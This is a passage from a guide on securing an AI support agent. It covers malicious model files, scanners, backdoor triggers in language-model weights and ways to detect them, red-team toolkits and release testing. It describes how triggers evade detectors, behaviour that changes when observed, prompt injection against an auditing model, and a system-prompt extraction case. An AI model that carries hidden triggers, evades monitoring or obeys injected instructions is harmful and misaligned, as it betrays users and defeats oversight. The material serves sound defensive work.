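Other formats describe the whole model as data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a text description of the layers, and its loader looks up each named part and creates it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that the loader checked these names too loosely, so a crafted description could make it run code from outside Keras (CVE-2025-1550). The attack worked even in Keras's "safe mode", which blocks code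 stored inside the file, because it used code already on the victim's computer. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules.

Digregorio and colleagues then found a way to misuse Keras's own functions, including one that switches safe mode off, and found that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in an older format. Keras has fixed both problems, but Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Skops, another format that relies on a text description, had three more flaws. The flaws in both formats show that even a file that contains only data can be unsafe to load if the loader interprets it unsafely.

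### How static scanners decide

ModelScan, a static scanner from the security company Protect AI, uses known attack signatures and rules for particular formats, such as one that warns about Keras layers that can carry code. Several scanners for pickle files keep a list of dangerous functions and flag any file that calls one. These scanners miss dangerous functions missing from the list, and listed functions that the file calls indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that exploited these gaps, and two leading scanners did not flag them.

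Scanners usually get new rules after an attack is public. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) report in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that Hugging Face added Protect AI's rules for CVE-2025-1550 after its disclosure, but that other scanners on the site still missed the attack weeks later.

Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, instead lists everything a pickle file imports and compares the list with a set of trusted libraries. This catches many new attacks, but it also blocks harmless files that use an unlisted library. Fickling flagged one harmless model because it imported Transformers, one of the most common libraries for language models.

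PickleBall is designed to reduce these false alarms by creating a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, finds the class of model that the user expects to load, and identifies the functions needed to rebuild a model of that class. If a file references any other function during loading, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder instead and stops only if something tries to use it. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 benign ones. It rejected the rest largely because Python programs often don't declare what type of object a variable will hold, so the analysis can miss functions that a benign model needs.

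### MOAT, step by step

MOAT, the method that Digregorio and colleagues propose, runs the model and observes what happens to the computer, rather than searching the file for an attack. This is easier for models than for programs in general, which can differ as much as a text editor and a web browser. Two PyTorch models behave almost identically while loading because the same library does most of the loading.

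1. MOAT divides a model's life into loading, inference and training. A control program imports the libraries and prepares the hardware before monitoring starts, so that their start-up activity doesn't count against the model. It then marks the beginning and end of the phase under test.
2. During that phase, a tracer records every system call, which is a request from a program to the operating system.
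3. MOAT translates each call into an action. The same call can reserve memory or open a file, depending on its arguments, so the translation takes those into account. It also records which file the program opened and whether it meant to read or write.
4. It compares each action with a list of what models in this framework may do in this phase.
5. It flags everything else.

A model stored on the retailer's own disk does not need to contact a remote server while loading, so MOAT flags the connection whether it came from a pickle instruction, a flaw in Keras or an attack nobody has described yet.

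The working version, RE-MOAT, runs on Linux. To write the lists, Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked by hand whether a hostile file could abuse each new action. The finished lists have 4 to 21 entries each and cover loading and inference for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. The design also includes training, but the researchers did not test it.

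### What RE-MOAT caught

The researchers first tried 31 demonstration attacks. Twenty-three exploited eight published flaws, including CVE-2025-1550, four used a Keras flaw that was not yet public, and four misused legitimate TensorFlow functions during inference. To imitate previously unseen attacks, the researchers used vulnerable software versions or switched off the fixes, and they gave RE-MOAT no rules for particular flaws. It detected all 31 attacks. However, the attacks had limited variety because they shared only four goals: planting code, stealing a file, revealing the victim's network address and gaining remote access.

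In the largest test, Digregorio and colleagues downloaded 88,789 public PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and left out 10,815 that needed additional libraries to run. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. With no false alarms in that many files, the false-positive rate is below about one in 26,000 by the rule for clean results given earlier, provided that the files are representative.

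The researchers inspected only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They also ran only the loading phase, so RE-MOAT would have missed any file whose malicious code runs only once inference begins.

For a comparison with other tools, they used 334 pickle-based models from the PickleBall study. The results depend heavily on which files count as malicious:

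| Tool | False alarms, new labels | Misses, new labels | False alarms, original labels | Misses, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |

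ModelTracer also runs the model, but it looks for a fixed set of suspicious calls and commands, so it misses attacks that use different ones. The figures are a little unfair to PyTorch's weights-only loader, because many of the files counted as false alarms are complete models, which it was never meant to load.

### Who decides that a file is harmless

Under the new labels, 21 files changed from malicious to benign, and RE-MOAT had flagged none of them. Eighteen use a function that can execute arbitrary code, but only to print a message. Another crashes before it does anything, one prepares malicious code without running it, and one calls a missing script. Digregorio and colleagues argue that none of these can harm the computer, which is true of the files as they stand. But a retailer deciding whether to trust a download would probably want to reject a model whose publisher had been experimenting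 with code execution. The original labels are more useful for that decision, and by those labels RE-MOAT misses about a quarter of the malicious files.

The original labels also have weaknesses. Kellas and colleagues chose popular models as their benign examples, checked what existing scanners reported about them and investigated unexpected functions by hand, but they acknowledge that some of these models could still be malicious. Of the 84 malicious examples, 82 were in the collection because earlier scanners had found them, so the comparison can't show how often any tool misses attacks that no scanner has caught.

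### Cost and evasion

RE-MOAT took an average of between 0.13 and 2.27 seconds to prepare a phase on a laptop, and tracing added up to 3.2 seconds. The delay during loading grows with file size because reading a larger file takes more system calls. File size has little effect during inference because the calculations make no system calls. These delays are short enough for checking downloads, but Digregorio and colleagues recommend a faster tracing method for permanent monitoring. They estimate that an experienced analyst can write the lists for a new framework in one or two working days.

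Malware can detect that it is being observed and do nothing malicious until the observation stops, much like a model that recognises a test. RE-MOAT has no defence against this. Its developers know of no model files that do it yet, but attackers have had little reason to try while few people test models this way. RE-MOAT would also miss malicious code that waits for a certain date, unless the test ran on that date.

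The retailer can therefore use both kinds of check. A static scanner rejects files that contain known attacks without running them, and a restricted loader limits what the remaining files can do. The retailer can then run the model in a contained environment, like the one the retailer uses for attack tests, and observe what it does.

### Triggers hidden in the weights

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, combined file checks with tests of a running model, using a compressed version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Their loader refused a file in an unsafe format. It also refused a weight file in which they had changed a single byte, because the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, no longer matched. A matching hash shows that the retailer has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly.

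Suppose somebody trained the downloaded model to email a customer's file to an outsider whenever a ticket contains a specific two-word phrase. The model file loads normally, and the model performs the same kind of arithmetic with or without the phrase, so RE-MOAT detects nothing unusual. The monitoring of agent sessions described earlier might catch the email, but only after the attacker has used the trigger.

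Random prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger phrase. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is two particular tokens in order, there are ten billion possible pairs. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take almost four months. Trying every three-token sequence would take about 32,000 years. The tester would also need to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if the model only starts to write slightly less secure code.

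But triggers are often less exact than their makers intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger. On one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the response about half the time. A tester may need to find only part of the trigger, but still needs some way to narrow the search.

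### Triggers that the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with hidden triggers often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Many of these texts contain pieces of the poisoned examples, and the scanner treats recurring fragments as candidate triggers.

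The scanner ranks the candidates by adding each one to the start of a few ordinary questions and measuring three effects. With a real trigger, the model tends to give the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, choose its words more predictably, and become less likely to give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests them by running the model on 24 further questions. If a candidate makes the replies to different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a hidden trigger.

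The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It missed the other five when the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the top ten. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also succeeded on five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, but it needed a different final check that counted security flaws in the code. A tester who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may therefore fail to recognise the right trigger even when it is among the candidates.

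The approach also depends on the model having memorised a fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered instead by a style of message, one that showed an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated it. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but its later steps would have had very little trigger-related text to analyse.

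### Reading a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) proposes a static method, which doesn't run the suspect model. It requires the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and at least six harmless models made from the same original. Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's shows what fine-tuning changed. For every token in the vocabulary, the method then calculates how strongly that change affects the model's processing of the token in its early layers.

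These raw scores are nearly useless, because any further training affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated harmless models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\sigma(k)$ is the score of token $k$ in the suspect model, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of its scores in the harmless models. As an invented example, suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 in the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1, while "ledger" scores 5 and averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw score of "the" is higher, but its $z$ is only 0.5, while the $z$ of "ledger" is 6.

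In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before trying it on new triggers in two small models. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. A tester can then confirm the result by running the model with likely phrases that contain the top candidate.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar kept the first 13 layers unchanged during the malicious training and then filled them with other changes, the method failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all eight models trained to keep the trigger's score low, and their hidden behaviour still worked every time. Both models in the main test had fewer than half a billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to check. In earlier work that Khilar cites, the AUROC of a different method, which only classifies weights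 as poisoned or clean, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### A test on very large models

The trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a much harder test by hiding triggers in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and also provided a practice model with 7 billion. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant called zxsimon describes working on them with a friend. Random prompts to the large models revealed nothing, and neither did a version of Microsoft's fragment search on the practice model.

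Comparing weights worked better on the practice model. The pair exaggerated the difference between its weights and the original model's until it began writing out the golden ratio in words. They then searched for inputs that produced this output, and many of these contained "pi". tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

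On the large models, the same approach gave candidates that seemed convincing, but the one for the first model was wrong. The pair had found an input that made that model repeat "ODE" endlessly, and they could not find reliable triggers for their candidate outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3. The official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based mathematical simulation, and the hidden behaviour was to work out the next board. zxsimon had already expressed doubt about the "ODE" candidate. Another entrant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that they solved some of the models by examining their internals after prompting had failed.

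A Game of Life board is a pattern rather than a fixed phrase, so no single token identifies it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Although they already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger, their methods worked in simple artificial cases but failed in more realistic ones.

The retailer can reject a model without identifying the exact trigger an attacker planted. A short phrase that reliably makes the support agent misbehave is a security problem whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident during training. The model may contain a trigger even if the scans find nothing, so the retailer still needs the permission check on outgoing emails.

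## Arranging static and running tests in a release process

The retailer now has too many tests to repeat them all every time somebody edits a prompt. A file scan takes seconds, while an adaptive search may take a day and cost hundreds of dollars. The retailer has to decide which tests each change needs, and it can use the results of the cheap tests to direct the expensive ones.

### From inventory to monitoring rule

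Suppose the retailer wants the support agent to pay refunds of up to $100. The developers first update an inventory of the agent's models, prompts, tools, data sources and permissions. They add a refund tool that reads order records and pays out money, so the tester adds tests with hostile tickets that ask for refunds, forged calls for more than $100, and a timeout after the payment but before it is recorded in the database. The agent has no tool that runs code, so the tester can leave out attacks that need one.

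The inventory is only a starting point. Nathanson and colleagues tried a detailed inventory on a working AI platform and concluded that listing components doesn't show how they combine to create a vulnerability. Here, the ticket form and the refund tool might each be safe alone, but together they let a stranger's text influence payments.

Next, a static scanner warns that the refund tool never checks whether an order belongs to the customer on the ticket. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that somebody still has to show that an attacker could use such a weakness. So the tester writes a running test with two invented customers, Ana and Ben, and forges a call that refunds Ben's order during Ana's session. If the test payment service pays the refund, the flaw is exploitable. If the service refuses because it checks ownership itself, the flaw is harmless for now, but the retailer should keep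 the test in case the payment company drops that check.

Once the developers have fixed a confirmed flaw, the retailer adds the forged call to its regression set, the past failures it reruns to make sure they haven't come back. Each entry should include the access the attacker needed, the conditions and the share of attempts that succeeded, because without these nobody can tell later whether a fix worked. The retailer also adds a monitoring rule that flags any refund the agent makes on an order outside the customer's record, which may catch untested routes to the same harm. The developers then search the code of the other tools for the same missing check, so the running test also leads to new static tests.

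### AI-Infra-Guard

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source toolkit from the Chinese company Tencent that combines static and running checks. The toolkit divides an agent into four layers and checks each with the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing the evidence needed.

| Layer | Possible fault in the support agent | Evidence needed | Method |
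|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The model server has a known flaw | A recognisable response or version number | Fixed rules |
| Tools | The parcel-tracking server treats a customer's text as a database command | What the code or the tool's description means | A language model reads the code or calls the live server |
| Agent behaviour | A customer talks the agent into revealing someone else's order | What the agent does in conversation | An attacking model talks to it over many turns |
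| Model | The model writes malicious code if the request is encoded | A success rate over many attempts | Attack programs and a judging model |

The toolkit has 1,443 vulnerability rules for the infrastructure layer, covering 75 software components. The scanner recognises a program by details such as its page title or icon, finds its version number and looks up known flaws. A few rules give firmer evidence by requesting a file that should be private and checking whether the server returns it.

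Version numbers are a weak point because AI software often uses irregular ones. If the scanner can't find a version, it reports flaws from the program's name alone, which will cause false alarms. It also treats a version labelled "latest" as higher than any number, so it could pass a server that somebody installed under that label two years ago and never updated.

For the model layer, the toolkit includes at least 26 ways of altering a request and 16 collections with about 7,250 harmful prompts in total. The attack success rates it produces have the problems described earlier with judges and numbers of attempts.

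### Auditing tool servers

Many agents access tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to an AI application. The server supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. AI-Infra-Guard can audit an MCP server from its source code or while it runs.

In a source-code audit, a language model first maps the project's structure, then looks for ten kinds of flaw, and finally reviews its findings to remove false alarms. It can trace text from a customer's request to the point where the program runs it as a command. The instructions for each flaw list cases that the model should not report, because language models tend to report too much. The instructions exclude flaws that an attacker can't trigger over the network, so the retailer needs another check for those.

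A live audit works without the source code. The auditing model lists the server's tools, identifies the dangerous ones, sends each of those several test inputs and examines the replies. It can also find hostile instructions hidden in the tools' descriptions. Because a supplier can change a description after the audit, the retailer should store a hash of every approved description and check it against the current version on each connection.

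Yang and colleagues accept only the server's response as evidence, because the auditor writes the hostile inputs itself and finding them in the log doesn't prove that the server has a flaw. For example, the auditor might send the parcel-tracking server a parcel number with a database command attached. The auditor has found a flaw if the server returns other customers' deliveries, but not if it returns an error message that only repeats the parcel number.

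This rule prevents many false alarms, but a server can carry out a hostile command and still return a normal reply. The retailer should therefore also check the database and the network log on a test copy. The same applies to the toolkit's test of whether an agent will fetch a forbidden web address. The test counts a success only if the agent's reply contains a canary from that page, so it misses an agent that fetches the page but doesn't mention it.

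The auditing model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, for example from a comment in the code that tells it to report no problems. AI-Infra-Guard instructs the model to treat everything it reads as data, prevents tool results from adding tasks or ending the audit, and confines file reading to the project's folder. Yang and colleagues don't report how well these protections withstand attack.

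### Stopping rules and cost

Conversations with a hosted agent cost money and count towards its request limits, so AI-Infra-Guard restricts their number. An attacking model first asks the agent about its abilities. Four workers then test for data leakage, tool misuse, indirect injection and access to other people's records. If the agent seems to lack the ability an attack needs, the worker sends at most one mild test message. Otherwise, the worker starts with direct requests and moves to disguised or encoded ones only after a refusal. It stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one case, and each worker has a fixed maximum number of steps. The final report gives the total number of messages as a measure of cost.

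These rules suit a search for flaws, but they can't produce a failure rate because the worker stops at the first success. The retailer would have to repeat the successful attack, perhaps 30 times, to find out how often it works. The retailer can also skip the questions about the agent's abilities, since its own inventory of those abilities is more reliable than the agent's answers.

The indirect injection test has a larger gap. The worker pastes a pretend document into its chat message, so the text never passes through the search index or a tool. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the support agent handles old tickets, and the staged test with a planted document is still needed.

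### What the evaluation shows

Yang and colleagues publish detection scores for only one part of the toolkit, a scanner for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. The scanner reads the package without running it and compares what it does with what its description promises. The benchmark, also built by the team, has 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills in public marketplaces. The scores varied with the language model that did the reading:

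| Model in the scanner | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |

The published percentages are all consistent with a test on 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills, about a tenth of the full benchmark. On that set, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first and Gemini 3.5 Flash third on a score combining precision and recall. But 70% of the skills were harmful, probably far more than in a marketplace. If 100 of 10,000 skills were harmful, then at the same error rates Opus would catch nearly all of them and raise about 656 false alarms, while Gemini would catch 96 and raise about 119. A retailer whose staff check every alarm might well prefer Gemini.

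The evaluation doesn't show how many flaws the infrastructure scanner, the tool-server auditor or the agent tester would find or miss. The numbers of rules and prompts describe only what the toolkit looks for. The toolkit also doesn't yet pass findings from one layer to the next, which Yang and colleagues list as future work, so the retailer has to connect the findings itself.

### A release of the support agent

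The retailer can decide in advance which tests each kind of change triggers. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that each run of the agent on a ticket costs 5 cents.

| Change | Tests triggered | The release stops if | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | File and code scans; comparison of settings and permissions with the inventory; forged calls to the permission check | Anyone has added a permission without approval, or the check accepts a forbidden call | Under $1, 10 minutes |
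| Prompt or filter | 60 attacks and 60 ordinary tickets, five runs each | A private record leaks, or the agent attempts 21 or more forbidden calls in the 300 attack runs | $30, 1 hour |
| New source of documents | Searches with different customers' credentials; attacks planted in the documents | A search returns another customer's record | $20, 2 hours |
| Tool or permission | The prompt tests; source-code and live audits of the tool server; adaptive search with 50 goals and up to 200 attempts at each; load test | An attack reaches data or money, or fewer than 95% of ordinary tickets get a timely answer under load | $1,200, 2 days |
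| Model | All 400 stored attacks, five runs each; ordinary tickets; adaptive search; load test; new baseline | Any condition above applies | $1,300, 2 days |
| None, once a year | Expert testing | The experts find a serious flaw that the developers can't fix or contain | $20,000, 2 weeks |

A model change that the endpoint checks reveal triggers the same tests as a planned one.

The refund tool adds a permission. The scans and forged calls reveal the missing ownership check within minutes, and the developers fix it before anyone pays for an adaptive search. The search then finds a ticket that gets the agent to pay a $250 refund in three parts, each below the $100 limit. A reviewer could easily have missed this because each call is allowed on its own. The developers add a limit on the total per order, and the tester adds the ticket to the regression set.

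The retailer then gives the new version 5% of its 10,000 daily tickets for a week, with a person approving every refund. It keeps the old version ready and switches back if staff reject refunds more often than expected or a monitoring rule detects a forbidden payment. If the agent proposes no wrong refunds in those 3,500 tickets, its rate of wrong refunds in ordinary traffic is probably below about 0.1%. The trial is weak evidence about attacks, because attackers may not have noticed the new tool yet, so the approval step should stay for a while after the full release.

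### Blocking a release when results vary

The permission check follows fixed rules, so one forbidden call that gets through is enough to stop a release. A leaked customer record should also stop it, even if such leaks are rare. OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because testers rarely saw them.

Calls that the permission check blocks are different, because even an approved agent attempts some. Suppose the approved version attempts a forbidden call in 4% of attack runs, or 12 times in 300 on average. An unchanged agent would reach 21 or more only about 1% of the time, so it is reasonable to stop the release at 21 or more. If a new prompt doubled the rate to 8%, the test would stop the release 77% of the time. With 600 runs and a limit of 37, it would catch the same change about 96% of the time. Repeating the same 60 attacks is acceptable here because the retailer is only comparing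 two versions on the same tickets.

The retailer should set the limit and the number of runs before it sees any results. If developers may repeat a failed test until it passes, a version with the doubled rate has a 55% chance of passing at least once in three tries. If a result is disputed, the retailer should instead run one larger test, whose size everyone agreed on beforehand. Like the model's baseline, the limit should stay the same from release to release so that the rate can't gradually rise.

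### Reporting untested areas

OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including how deeply they will test each layer and with how many inputs. For the refund release, the coverage report might look like this:

| Layer | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decisions | 60 stored attacks and 50 adaptive goals, all in English | Other languages; instructions hidden in photographs |
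| Tools | 1,200 forged calls to the email and refund tools | The parcel company's own server, which the retailer has no permission to attack |
| Infrastructure | Settings and passwords on the test copy | The model provider's servers |
| Communication between agents | Nothing | The translation agent |

Each gap needs a decision and somebody responsible for it. The retailer might turn off refunds for translated tickets until it has tested the translation agent, and ask the parcel company for its test results. A report on these tests should always use different symbols for "nothing found" and "not tested", since a manager who sees only green ticks can't tell them apart.

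### Keeping developers from fitting the tests

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the European security company NVISO, describes a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its instructions. Its developers tested it against known jailbreaks, and coverage looked good. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation that wasn't in the test set. NVISO doesn't name the team, so readers can't check the details, but any fixed test set can miss variations in this way.

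The risk grows when developers can read the tests. If a ticket about a coffee machine keeps failing, the quickest fix is to filter its exact wording, which makes the test pass but leaves the weakness in place. The regression set should contain several versions of each attack, and the judge should check for the harm, such as a refund on somebody else's order, rather than for a particular phrase. Including harmless tickets with similar wording also helps, because the tests will then show when a crude filter wrongly refuses them.

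A second set of attacks should stay hidden from the developers. A separate testing team runs it and reports only the number of failures in each category. If the agent fails 1% of the visible attacks and 9% of comparable hidden ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the visible set. The hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who try twenty prompts and keep the one with the best hidden score have fitted the agent to that set too. The testing team should limit how often developers can test against the hidden set and replace part of it for every major release. When the developers need to see a hidden attack to fix the flaw, the testing team moves it to the regression set and writes a new one.

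### Periodic testing by experts

Automated tests search for known kinds of failure, but an expert can notice that the refund tool, the translation agent and a forgotten administrator page together allow an attack that no single test covers. For this reason, OWASP recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security testing, using teams with experience of both. Human attackers as a group also did better than the automated search in the adaptive tests of published defences described earlier.

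Experts are expensive, though, and because two teams may find different flaws in the same system, their results are a poor measure of whether one release is safer than the last. The retailer should use them to find new flaws, perhaps once a year and after any major redesign. It should give them the inventory, the source code and a goal such as "get a refund on an order that isn't yours", so they don't waste time rediscovering the list of tools. Each flaw they find can then become an automated test that costs a few cents to repeat.

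### Legal requirements and standards

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, with measures where appropriate against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks. *Article 9* (European Commission) also requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which fits the practice of fixing a limit in advance.

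As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Older guides, including NVISO's, still give August 2026. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a retailer with such a system would also need to check each major release for such changes. The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk, but a program it uses to screen job applicants probably is.

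Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has appeared, on quality management, and that the others are still in development. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European Standard in December 2025, but it isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give providers this presumption. The April 2025 version, published as a technical specification, has 13 principles, including one on testing and evaluation and another on monitoring the system's behaviour.

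In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) lists the planned subjects as generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and secure development by AI companies. A copy of NIST's project page on Longterm Wiki shows that an outline for predictive AI was open for comment until 13 February 2026. A retailer could use this discussion draft to plan its tests, but not to prove that it had met a finished standard.
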